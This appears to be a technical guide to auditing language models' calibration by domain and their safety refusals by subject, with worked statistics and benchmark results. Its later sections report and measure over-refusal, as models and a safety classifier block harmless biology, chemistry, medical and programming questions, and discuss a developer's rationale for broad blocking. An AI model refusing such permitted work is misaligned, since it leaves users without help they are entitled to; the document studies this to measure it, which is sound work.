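Hedged answers need the most care, so I'd count them first as answers and then as abstentions, and calculate each domain's results both ways. If a domain changes from over-claiming to under-claiming between the two counts, the auditor should report both results.

Jung and Gonen's coding scheme is useful for classifying the reasons behind abstentions. It separates replies that express uncertainty, suggest a different term, ask for context, guess from the parts of the term, or say that the requested detail doesn't apply. Replies saying that the detail doesn't apply were more common for well-known concepts. A model that says a concept has no particular place of discovery, for example, may be correct, and coding its answer as an abstention would make the model look too cautious.

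An abstention can also contain errors. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand and found that 23 included specific claims about related concepts. Eleven of those 23, or 17% of the 64, contained something false.

Simple keyword rules miss many abstentions. In Moon's main test without the added line, 12.7% of replies contained an explicit abstention in the first sentence. Another 7.7% did not, but a language model grader classified them as making no real attempt to answer. For three of the four model families, nearly all abstentions were in this second group, so a keyword rule found almost none of them.

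To check the graders, Moon labelled 240 randomly chosen replies without knowing which model had written them or how the graders had scored them. A Claude model served as a second rater. The main grader agreed with the final labels on 97.1% of the replies, and the keyword rule on 83.8%. On another 60 replies where the main grader and the keyword rule disagreed, the main grader matched the labels 87% of the time and the keyword rule 10%. Jung and Gonen had four people label 120 replies, and their grader agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with one another.

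Comparing domains requires a hand-labelled sample with enough replies from each one. Suppose a model is right on 80% of questions in both law and chemistry, but the grader rejects 5% of the right answers in chemistry because of unusual notation. Measured accuracy in chemistry falls to 76%, and the model seems to over-claim by 4 points more there than in law. A high agreement rate across all domains wouldn't reveal this.

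Mistakes in the answer key have the same effect. Meyer and colleagues inspected every answer marked wrong and found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Sonnet's were right. They also dropped one disputed question. Accuracy rose from 86% to 91% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 92% for Sonnet. They didn't mention checking the answers marked right. Inspecting only the errors can raise measured accuracy but not lower it, so an auditor should check a sample of both. In a separate test on biographies, they corrected the labels of 15 of the 20 claims that an automatic grader had marked as contradicting the source.

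An auditor should also check the script that reads the replies. The *Know2Guess* script fills in a confidence of 50 when a reply doesn't state one, and the same practice produced a false finding in the Atlas. The auditor should leave missing values blank and count them separately for each domain.

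## Calculating the error in each domain and its margin

Once the auditor has graded and coded the replies, only calculation remains. The invented results below are for a model that was given 1,000 questions in four domains. It states only three levels of confidence, and it answers when it is 95% or 80% sure and declines when it is 60% sure. Requiring it to answer every question doesn't change the answers it gives when it is allowed to decline. It never refuses on policy grounds. The penalty for a wrong answer is three times the reward for a right one, so the break-even probability is 0.75.

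| Domain | Questions | Right at 95% (answered) | Right at 80% (answered) | Right at 60% (declined) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 400 | 187 of 220 | 80 of 120 | 34 of 60 |
| Chemistry | 250 | 117 of 130 | 62 of 80 | 22 of 40 |
| History | 250 | 96 of 100 | 60 of 70 | 66 of 80 |
| Medicine | 100 | 43 of 50 | 21 of 30 | 11 of 20 |

These counts are enough to calculate every measure:

| Measure | Law | Chemistry | History | Medicine |
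|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all questions | 75.3% | 80.4% | 88.8% | 75.0% |
| Mean confidence | 85.3% | 84.6% | 79.6% | 83.5% |
| Signed error (points) | +10.0 | +4.2 | −9.2 | +8.5 |
| 95% margin on signed error | ±4.1 | ±4.7 | ±4.0 | ±8.2 |
| AUROC | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Coverage | 85% | 84% | 68% | 80% |
| Selective risk | 21.5% | 14.8% | 8.2% | 20.0% |
| Answers below break-even (share of questions) | 30% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
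| Abstentions above break-even (share of questions) | 0% | 0% | 32% | 0% |

In law, the model is right on 301 of 400 questions, and its mean confidence is (220 × 95 + 120 × 80 + 60 × 60)/400, or 85.3%. It answers 340 of the questions and gets 73 of those wrong, so its coverage is 340/400, or 85%, and its selective risk is 73/340, or 21.5%. To calculate AUROC, we pair each of the 301 right answers with each of the 99 wrong ones, which makes 29,799 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 14,422 pairs and ties in 10,255, so AUROC is (14,422 + 10,255/2)/29,799 = 0.66.

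Over all 1,000 questions, the signed error is only +3.6 points, because the under-claiming in history cancels much of the over-claiming elsewhere. AUROC is nearly the same in every domain, so the model ranks its answers about equally well in law and in history, but its confidence is too high in law and too low in history.

### Decisions on the wrong side of break-even

The last two rows of the table compare the model's decisions with the break-even probability. In law, the answers given at 80% confidence were right only 67% of the time, so all 120 count as answers below break-even. They earned 80 points and lost 120, a net loss of 40. This loss doesn't show in law's selective risk, which is 21.5%, under the 25% that a break-even of 0.75 allows. The risk stays under that limit because the answers given at 95% confidence make up for the others.

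In history, the model would have been right on 66 of the 80 questions it declined, or 83%. Answering them would have earned 66 points and lost 42, so the model gave up a net 24 points by declining.

An auditor can judge abstentions only in groups, because the break-even rule depends on the chance of being right, which a single answer can't show. Of the 60 law questions the model declined, it would have got 34 right. It would be a mistake to count those 34 as under-claiming, since the model couldn't have picked them out in advance, and answering all 60 at 57% accuracy would have lost points. Nor does a single wrong answer show over-claiming, since the model may have had a high enough chance of being right to justify answering.

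The groups need to be large enough too. The 95% interval for law's 67% is 58% to 74.5%. Its upper end is just below the 75% break-even point, so the evidence for over-claiming there is reasonably good. The interval for the history abstentions is 73% to 89%, which includes 75%, so the auditor would need about 130 abstentions at the same accuracy to show that the model should have answered. In medicine, the interval for the 30 answers given at 80% confidence is 52% to 83%, which is too wide to support a conclusion. The auditor must also fix the groups before anyone looks at the results, for the same reason as the domains.

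### How many questions each domain needs

The margin on the signed error comes from the standard error, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives by treating the questions as a random sample from a much larger set. For each question, take confidence minus 1 if the answer is right, or confidence minus 0 if it is wrong. With s as the standard deviation of these differences and n as the number of questions,

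$$\text{margin} = 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

For planning, it's usually good enough to replace s with $\sqrt{a(1-a)}$, where a is the expected accuracy. That gives these sample sizes:

| Aim | Accuracy | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| One domain, ±8 points | 80% | 100 |
| One domain, ±5 points | 80% | 250 |
| One domain, ±3 points | 80% | about 680 |
| Difference between two domains, ±5 points | 80% | about 490 in each |
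| One topic, ±26 points | 50% | 14 |

The last row shows the result for an auditor who uses the 600 public questions of AA-Omniscience, which cover 42 topics. The full set of 6,000 has about 143 questions per topic, which gives a margin of about 8 points. Jackson and colleagues score each model on a single run because the index barely changed over ten repetitions in a sample of models. A different set of questions on the same topic could still give another result.

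Comparing two domains takes more questions because both estimates are noisy. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}.$$

Miller reduces the noise in comparisons of two models by pairing their scores on each question, which isn't possible for two domains. In the example, the signed errors in law and chemistry differ by 5.8 points, with a margin of 6.2, so the difference could be chance. The example therefore doesn't show that the model is worse calibrated in law, even though law's signed error is clearly above zero and chemistry's isn't.

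An audit with these sample sizes can also miss an error. With 490 questions in each domain, a test at the 5% level would detect a true difference of 5 points only about half the time. By Miller's sample-size formula, detecting it 80% of the time would take about 1,000 questions in each domain.

Questions that share a source provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Miller tested Anthropic models on a reading benchmark with several questions per passage, and the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. An auditor would need about nine times as many questions to bring the error down to that lower figure. If a law domain has 250 questions about 25 contracts, the calculation has to treat each contract as a cluster.

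Asking each question several times reduces the variance of measured accuracy only up to a limit, while adding new questions can keep reducing it. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, asking each question four times instead of once halves the variance, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds.

The simple margin is too narrow for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known accuracy and found that 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. If a model gets every question right, the interval shrinks to nothing. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. With measured accuracy a and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

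$$\frac{a + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For a model that gets 14 out of 14 right, the Wilson interval for accuracy is 78% to 100%. Since stated confidence varies much less than correctness, subtracting the ends of this interval from mean confidence gives a reasonable interval for the signed error.

If a language model grades the answers, its mistakes add a further margin of error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives an interval that includes the uncertainty from the hand-labelled sample used to check the grader. Suppose the 5% rejection rate in the earlier chemistry example came from hand-checking 100 right answers. The true rate could be from 2% to 11%, so the false over-claiming could be between 2 and 9 points. Only more hand-labelling can narrow this range.

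### Why ECE is too high in small domains

The signed error is unbiased even in small samples, but opposite errors at different confidence levels can cancel out. Calibration error reduces to this measure when all answers go into a single bin, and *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) calls a zero on it "a very weak calibration guarantee". An auditor therefore also needs ECE, which is biased in small samples.

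The bias arises because ECE drops the sign of each bin's gap. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 20 answers at 80% confidence. It should get 16 right, but by chance it will often get 14 or 18, and both count as an error of 10 points. The average gap from chance alone is about 7 points. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times with 200 answers each and consistently measured a substantial ECE.

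This makes small domains look worse than large ones. If the model in the example were perfectly calibrated, its expected ECE would be about 0.02 in law, 0.03 in chemistry and 0.05 in medicine. Its measured ECE in chemistry is 0.042, much of which could be noise. Subtracting the expected value isn't a valid correction, though, because the bias gets smaller as the real error grows.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, study a better correction that comes from weather forecasting. It works on squared gaps and subtracts an estimate of the noise in each bin:

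$$\hat{E}^2 = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\left[(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m)^2 - \frac{\text{acc}_m(1-\text{acc}_m)}{n_m - 1}\right]$$

Without the second term, each bin adds a bias of roughly 1/N, so the total bias grows with the number of bins. After the square root is taken, the correction lowers law's error only from 10.5 to 9.7 points, but it lowers medicine's from 8.7 to 3.9. Chemistry's squared error becomes slightly negative, which an auditor would report as zero.

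The corrected figure for medicine is still unreliable. The true value of this measure can't be smaller than the true signed error, yet the corrected figure of 3.9 is less than half the measured signed error of 8.5. The correction removes bias, but using only 100 questions leaves a lot of noise. The correction also works only for squared error, not ordinary ECE, and *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing* (2025) notes that an unbiased estimate of ordinary ECE is impossible in general.

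Wide bins can also make the error look too small. Kumar and colleagues found that using 15 bins on an image classifier gave an error of about 0.02, when the true figure was at least twice that. Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins with equal numbers of answers. Their method increases the number of bins as long as accuracy keeps rising from one bin to the next. It did better on miscalibrated models, while the noise-subtracting correction did better on calibrated ones. Bins are easier to choose when a model states only a few round numbers, since each number can be its own bin, as in the example.

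Many researchers compute confidence intervals for calibration error with the bootstrap, which recalculates the error on random resamples of the answers. In *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error*, Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024) found that bootstrap intervals contain the true value too rarely, especially when a model is close to calibrated. They derive an interval for the squared ℓ₂ calibration error that includes zero when the data can't distinguish the model from a calibrated one.

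A low ECE doesn't guarantee good discrimination, even when the ECE is estimated accurately. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* that ECE can look deceptively low when a model is accurate and its confidence is always very high. They advise reporting ECE only alongside calibration plots and other measures such as AUROC.

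### AUROC when errors are rare

The precision of AUROC depends mostly on the number of wrong answers. Strong models give few, which is why single-model profiles in Cacioli's Atlas are so unstable. In the example, the 95% margin on AUROC is about ±0.06 in law, with 99 wrong answers, and ±0.12 in medicine, with 25. If the model had made only 5 errors in medicine, and they varied as much as the 25 do, the margin would be at least ±0.23, wide enough to range from useless confidence to very good confidence.

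An auditor who wants to compare discrimination between domains should choose a sample size that yields a target number of wrong answers. In chemistry, 49 wrong answers give a margin of ±0.08 on the AUROC. Getting 50 wrong answers takes 250 questions at 80% accuracy and 1,000 at 95%. Adding harder questions reduces the number needed, but the AUROC then applies to a harder set of questions than the one users ask.

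### False alarms across many domains

Even if a model is perfectly calibrated everywhere, a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of flagging any given domain. With 20 domains, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64.$$

If 42 topics have no real error and each is tested independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 88%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of 20 domains is tested at the 0.25% level. The correction also makes the audit miss more real errors. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) gives the example of a child-care trial at eight sites, where the correction reduced the number of significant effects from seven to five.

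Holm's correction gives the same protection and misses fewer real errors. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and, with four domains, multiplies them by 4, 3, 2 and 1. No adjusted value may be lower than the one before it. The table also shows the pooled estimates explained below:

| Domain | Signed error | p-value | Holm-adjusted p-value | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | +10.0 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | +9.6 |
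| History | −9.2 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | −8.5 |
| Medicine | +8.5 | 0.042 | 0.084 | +7.5 |
| Chemistry | +4.2 | 0.079 | 0.084 | +4.1 |

Medicine would count as over-claiming if it were the only domain tested, but after the correction it doesn't. Its error could still be as large as law's, so the auditor should collect more medical questions before calling the model calibrated there. Chemistry has the same adjusted value as medicine only because the adjusted values aren't allowed to fall.

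*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) compared the accuracy of nine models on MMLU. After Holm's correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.065. The correction covered all 36 possible pairs of models, although the paper highlighted only eight. Likewise, an auditor who compares every pair among 20 domains runs 190 tests and has to correct for all of them, including those left out of the report.

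One number can also summarise all the domains. Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated in every group at once. In *Measuring multi-calibration*, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) measure how far a model falls short of this. For each group, they sort the answers by confidence and keep a running total of correctness minus confidence, divided by the number of answers. The group's error, D, is the highest point of that total minus the lowest, counting its start at zero. Opposite errors at different confidence levels don't fully cancel, because the total goes up and then down. Over the 1,000 questions in the example, D is 4.9 points, compared with a signed error of 3.6.

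The final measure is the largest error after scaling each group by its noise:

$$M = \max_k \; D_k\,\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the noise expected in group k if the model were calibrated, and $\sigma_0$ is the noise for the whole set. In the example M is 0.066, and it comes from law. The scaling matters a lot when some groups are tiny. Guy and colleagues tested it on predictions of which of 134,094 Californian households owned a tablet computer. Recalibration reduced M from 0.057 to 0.017, but without the scaling the measure rose from 0.41 to 0.53, because it mostly reflected noise in the smallest groups. M can't replace the table of signed errors, since it doesn't show whether the model over-claims or under-claims in the worst domain. It can also miss a serious error in a small domain when a large domain is badly calibrated.

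### Partial pooling

Holm's correction makes it harder to call an error real, but it leaves the estimate unchanged. Gelman and colleagues prefer *partial pooling*, which moves each estimate toward the mean of all the groups, and moves noisy estimates furthest:

$$\text{pooled}_d = \text{mean} + w_d\,(\text{estimate}_d - \text{mean}), \qquad w_d = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \text{SE}_d^2}$$

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true errors across domains. A simple estimate of τ² is the variance of the measured errors minus the average squared standard error. In the example that is 76.3 − 7.9 = 68.4, so τ is about 8 points. The weight is 0.94 for law and 0.80 for medicine, so medicine's estimate moves from +8.5 to +7.5, toward the mean of +3.4.

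The estimates move so little because the domains differ from each other by much more than the noise in their measured errors. If the same medical result came from only 25 questions, medicine's weight would be 0.49 and its estimate would fall to +5.9. A topic with 14 questions and 50% accuracy would have a weight of 0.28, so an apparent error 20 points above the mean would shrink to less than 6 points above it.

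*Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) proves that this kind of pooling lowers the average squared error. If τ and the mean are known, the error falls to w times its original value, a drop of about 20% for medicine. With only four domains, though, the estimate of τ is very imprecise. A full multilevel model accounts for that uncertainty. Pooling works better with 20 domains than with four.

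Pooling can lower the average error without improving the estimate for every domain. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) shows that pooling is most likely to help a group whose estimate is noisy and whose true value is near the centre, and most likely to hurt one whose estimate is precise or whose true value is far from the centre. This is a drawback in an audit for opposite errors, because the domain that differs from the rest is often the one the auditor is looking for. History is the only domain where the model under-claims, and pooling pulls its estimate toward over-claiming. With fewer history questions, pooling could have hidden most of this error, so the auditor should report the unpooled estimates too.

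Gelman and colleagues note that a multilevel model can pull each group's estimate toward a regression line instead of a common mean. If signed error is regressed on accuracy, as in the matched-accuracy test, the line predicts less over-claiming in an easy domain like history than in a hard one like law, so pooling no longer pulls their estimates toward the same value.

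## Auditing safety refusals by subject

The calculations so far all depend on whether a model's answers are correct, but correctness doesn't determine whether a safety refusal was a mistake. An auditor has to compare the refusal with a policy on which requests should get an answer, so two auditors with different policies can disagree about which refusals in the same replies were mistakes.

A model can depart from such a policy by refusing a request that the policy allows (*over-refusal*) or by answering one that it forbids (*harmful compliance*). To measure both by subject, an auditor needs a set of harmless prompts and a set of hazardous ones for each subject.

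A refusal may come from the model's training or from a *classifier*, a smaller AI system that the developer puts between the user and the model to screen requests. If a classifier blocks a chemistry question, an auditor learns nothing about the model from the block, and retraining the model wouldn't remove it. The developer can also change the classifier at any time without releasing a new model.

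### Claude Fable 5 and the biology classifier

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, classifiers screened every prompt for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI engineering. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, flagged prompts never reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered them instead, which Anthropic calls a *fallback*. API customers got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback themselves.

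According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately used a broad classifier that blocked almost all biology requests at launch, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. It reasoned that wrongly answering a request could do far more harm than wrongly refusing one. Its tests had found that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, and such a person is often hard to distinguish from a researcher, since making a live vaccine also requires growing the pathogen. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

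This argument has the same form as the break-even rule for answering and abstaining. Let q be the chance that a request serves a harmful project, H the extra harm if Fable 5 answers it, and B the loss to a legitimate user if it doesn't. Blocking is better when qH is greater than (1 − q)B, which rearranges to

$$q > \frac{B}{B+H}.$$

If H is 10,000 times B, Anthropic should block any type of request that is harmful more than about once in 10,000 times. A very high rate of false alarms can therefore be reasonable.

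The rule doesn't justify blocking everything, because H includes only the harm that Fable 5 adds beyond what the older model would cause. For a school question about natural selection, which both models can answer, H is close to zero and blocking prevents almost no harm. B is also small if Opus answers in Fable 5's place, but it is larger for an API customer who gets no answer.

Users complained immediately. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello'*, reported refusals of harmless questions, along with Anthropic's statement that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. An independent test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, found how unevenly those blocks fell. It put 15 multiple-choice exam questions from each of eight MMLU subjects to Fable 5:

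| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how many phases can exist at equilibrium in a chemical mixture.

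These results are compatible with Anthropic's average, because a classifier can block nearly every biology question and still trigger in under 5% of sessions if few sessions involve biology. The test's overall rate of 36% is no more informative, since it depends on how many of the eight subjects are close to biology.

With 15 questions per subject, only the large differences are reliable. Fable 5's classifier blocked all 15 school biology questions and 11 of the 15 virology questions, but this difference could easily be chance (p is about 0.10). The true block rate for computer security could be as high as 20%, even though the classifier blocked none of those questions. The questions were also the first 15 in each MMLU subject, not a random sample.

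### What an 85% cut leaves out

In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should block, consulted experts on the changes and retrained the classifier. It said this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products, mainly helping users with everyday health questions and schoolwork. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an older model, by then Opus 5, so Anthropic continued to consider Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research.

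The 85% is a relative reduction, and Anthropic didn't publish the block rate before or after the update. If the classifier had been blocking nearly all biology requests until then, it would still block roughly 15%, provided people asked the same mix of questions. But Anthropic might already have loosened the classifier between June and August, in which case the remaining share would be smaller.

The figure also averages over everything users ask. Suppose the old classifier blocked 1,000 biology requests a day, 900 about health and homework and 100 from professional researchers. If the new one lets through 850 of the 900 and none of the 100, fallbacks drop by 85% while the researchers see no change. Actual researchers may have seen almost as little change, given what Anthropic says remains blocked.

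Anthropic also did not publish how many hazardous requests each version missed. It said only that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research biology. Without the miss rates, an outsider can't tell whether the classifier got better at separating harmless requests from dangerous ones or just became more permissive. Anthropic describes both changes, saying that the boundary moved and that the classifier got better at subtle distinctions.

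According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, biology was among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates by September, but the page gives no numbers. Anthropic defines a false positive as a block on content outside the classifier's intended scope. That scope includes dual-use research, so blocking a virologist's legitimate question about drug design wouldn't count as a false positive.

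Researchers continued to complain about the number of refusals and their inconsistency. Constantinides and Quick (2026), in *Asking open models about molecular biology*, report that an earlier Claude Opus model refused to discuss the structure of DNA or say what a k-mer is (a stretch of k letters in a genetic sequence), but freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses in the same week. They also asked Claude Opus 5.5 and five other models to research how saponin, a soap-like compound, breaks open human cells in clinical samples. Only Opus 5.5 refused. Quick, a molecular biologist, scored the other models' reports between 60% and 85%. One question can't establish a refusal rate, but it's a realistic example of the work Anthropic's safeguards interrupted.

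### BioTIER and its two scores

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, provide what the 85% figure lacks, which is a fixed set of prompts with both errors scored separately. They work at SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation. Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote the benchmark's 542 prompts, and each prompt went through three rounds of review. The prompts fall into three tiers:

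| Tier | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Almost nobody |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Everyone |

The *refuse score* is the share of prompts in the first two tiers that a model refuses, and the *permit score* is the share of third-tier prompts that it answers. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models between April and July 2026, running each prompt ten times. Refuse scores ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. Most permit scores were above 98%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 had both the highest refuse score and the lowest permit score, at 76.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 had a similar refuse score of 95.5% and permit score of 78.7%.

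The third tier deliberately includes 60 harmless prompts about sensitive topics, such as the history of biological weapons programmes and the principles of laboratory safety. The other 84 cover ordinary biology. Marshall and colleagues conclude that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were too strict near the boundary and didn't restrict biology broadly. Their breakdown by theme mostly supports this:

| Model | Sensitive but harmless prompts refused | Ordinary biology prompts refused |
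|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23 of 60 (38%) | 10 of 84 (12%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21 of 60 (35%) | 7 of 84 (8%) |

Even so, refusing 8% to 12% of ordinary biology is a lot when most models refuse under 2% of the whole tier. Sonnet 4.6 refused three of the six prompts on protein engineering and five of the six on the evolution of pathogens, but six prompts per theme are too few to rank the themes. Five refusals out of six, for example, are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. An auditor needs roughly 200 harmless prompts in each subject to measure a refusal rate of about 5% to within 3 points.

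The refuse score can also hide variation by topic, so a model with a high overall score isn't necessarily cautious about every dangerous topic. On one theme, which Marshall and colleagues leave unnamed for safety reasons, 36 of the 52 models answered every prompt, and even Sonnet 4.6 answered half of them.

BioTIER's scoring combines several behaviours that an audit should separate. A panel of three models marks a reply as an answer if it contains the substance of what the user asked for, even if it is incomplete or includes warnings. The panel marks generic information as a refusal, so a model that knows too little to be specific gets credit for caution on the hazardous prompts and a penalty on the harmless ones. The scoring also does not depend on whether answers are correct.

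The harmless prompts also tend to be shorter and more conceptual than the hazardous ones. A model could therefore score fairly well by responding to a prompt's style rather than its risk. An auditor can reduce this problem by matching the two sets in length and level of detail.

### Changes between repeat runs

Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four models in July, and SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports further runs from October and November. In each comparison, the prompts were the same:

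| Model | Period | Refuse score | Permit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May to July | 45.5% to 73.5% | Within about 2 points |
| GPT-5.5 | May to July | 67.2% to 52.3% | Within about 2 points |
| Grok 4.20 | May to July | 80.2% to 68.0% | Within about 2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May to July | 94.9% to 95.0% | Within about 2 points |
| Grok 4.7 | October to November | 88.5% to about 80% | 97% to 99% throughout |
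| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October to 5 November | About 99% throughout | 37.3% to 56.7% |

The changes in Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 came with changes in how often the API blocked requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals went from entirely written replies to almost entirely API blocks, which suggests that Google added or tightened a classifier. The refusal rate in a developer's launch documents may therefore be out of date within weeks, and auditors should test all subjects on the same day. An auditor who tested Opus 5.5 on chemistry on 29 October and on biology on 5 November could have mistaken a safeguard update for a difference between the subjects.

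Opus 5.5's result is especially useful for judging the August update because Anthropic deployed the model with safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1. Its permit score of 37.3% means that it refused the equivalent of about 90 of the 144 harmless prompts in the expert-written set. At most 60 of those refusals could have been for sensitive prompts, so it must have refused at least 30 of the 84 prompts on ordinary biology. Almost three months after Anthropic announced its 85% cut, Opus 5.5 was still blocking at least a third of the ordinary biology prompts.

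The two figures are consistent because many of the biology questions people ask Claude are about symptoms or homework, while the BioTIER prompts are closer to what a biologist might ask. By 5 November, Opus 5.5 refused the equivalent of about 62 prompts, so its remaining refusals could be almost entirely on the sensitive topics, though the score alone can't confirm this.

### Whether refusing more makes a model safer

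BioTIER offers some support for the idea that developers can prevent harmful compliance only by making models refuse more of everything, including harmless prompts. The models with the highest refuse scores also refused the most harmless prompts. Marshall and colleagues also cite OR-Bench, an earlier benchmark that found a strong correlation across 32 models between blocking toxic prompts and wrongly rejecting harmless ones.

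Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, reach the opposite conclusion. They audited 21 open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download them, and found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (r = −0.03). They did so on OR-Bench's own prompts, with these results among others:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts answered harmfully |
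|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

The near-zero correlation depends heavily on Airavata, a small Indian model that did badly on both measures. Without it, the correlation across the other 20 models is about −0.40, so those that refused more harmless prompts tended to comply less with toxic ones. With so few models, this could still be chance. But the data are compatible with a moderate trade-off, so they don't establish that the two errors are independent.

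The individual models are stronger evidence than the correlation. Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both errors, so a model can be safe on these prompts without refusing many harmless ones. Airavata shows that frequent refusals don't guarantee safety. An auditor can't infer one rate from the other, so both have to be measured. But these are older open-weight models, and none was tested on prompts as close to the boundary as BioTIER's.

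Over-refusal is also easier to measure consistently. Al Hasan and Biswas had two models grade every reply, and the graders' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.99 across models and benchmarks. Their rates of harmful compliance correlated at only 0.36. For Llama-3.1-8B, one grader found harmful compliance ten times as often as the other (1.12% against 0.11%). They disagreed mostly about replies that gave partial help or began with a warning. (The paper reports a check of 50 disagreements in which a person sided with one grader 47 times and the other 41 times. That can't be right, because nobody can agree with both sides of a disagreement.)

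Outside biology, published refusal rates on harmless prompts are scarce, and few are broken down by academic subject. Apart from the small Fable 5 test, the clearest results are about groups of people. On one set of statements about demographic groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. In one case, Llama-3-8B treated a user's statement of pride in being Jewish as potentially discriminatory. A word associated with risk can alone trigger a refusal, and such words are more common in some subjects than in others. For example, Llama-2 refused to explain how to "kill" a Python process, an ordinary programming request.

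### Refusal rates that don't measure over-refusal

A high refusal rate in one category doesn't show over-refusal unless the prompts are harmless. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 538 risky Chinese prompts and 8,877 altered versions of them. They measured the share of safe replies that contained typical refusal phrases. For Qwen3.5-397B, it was 77.7% for sexual and vulgar content, 70.7% for violence and terrorism, and 70.2% for illegal activities.

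Of the model's safe replies about sexual content, about 78% contained a refusal phrase, and the other 22% stayed safe in some other way, such as correcting a false claim. The paper warns that such shares don't estimate over-refusal of normal requests, because the benchmark has no harmless prompts. A refusal may be the best possible reply to many of its prompts, so a model whose safe replies all contained a refusal phrase might be making no mistakes.

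An audit that reports only one refusal rate per subject can be misleading, even if it includes harmless prompts. Suppose a model refuses 5% of harmless prompts and 90% of hazardous ones in both chemistry and history. If 40% of the chemistry prompts are hazardous but only 10% of the history prompts are, its overall refusal rate is 39% in chemistry and 13.5% in history. The model seems nearly three times as cautious in chemistry, although it treats the two subjects identically.

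Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by giving every group the same mix of harmless and toxic prompts:

$$\text{adjusted rate}_d = \sum_t P(\text{refusal} \mid d, t)\,P(t)$$

Here d is the group or subject, t is the type of prompt, and P(t) is the share of that type in the whole benchmark. If a quarter of all prompts are hazardous, the adjusted rate in the example is 26.25% for both subjects. In the paper's data the correction was small, at most about 2 points for the models it highlights. Reporting the two rates separately is simpler, and it separates over-refusal from correct refusals, which the adjusted rate combines.

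### Telling deliberate caution from miscalibration

A developer might answer a finding of over-refusal by saying that it chose to be careful. An auditor can test that claim with four checks:

| Check | Points to deliberate caution | Points to miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | It covers the requests that the system refused | It says to answer them |
| Refusals by level of risk | They increase with risk | Low-risk requests get as many as high-risk ones |
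| Repeats and rewordings | The decision stays the same | The decision changes with no change in risk |
| Later versions | More harmless answers come with more hazardous ones | Harmless answers increase alone |

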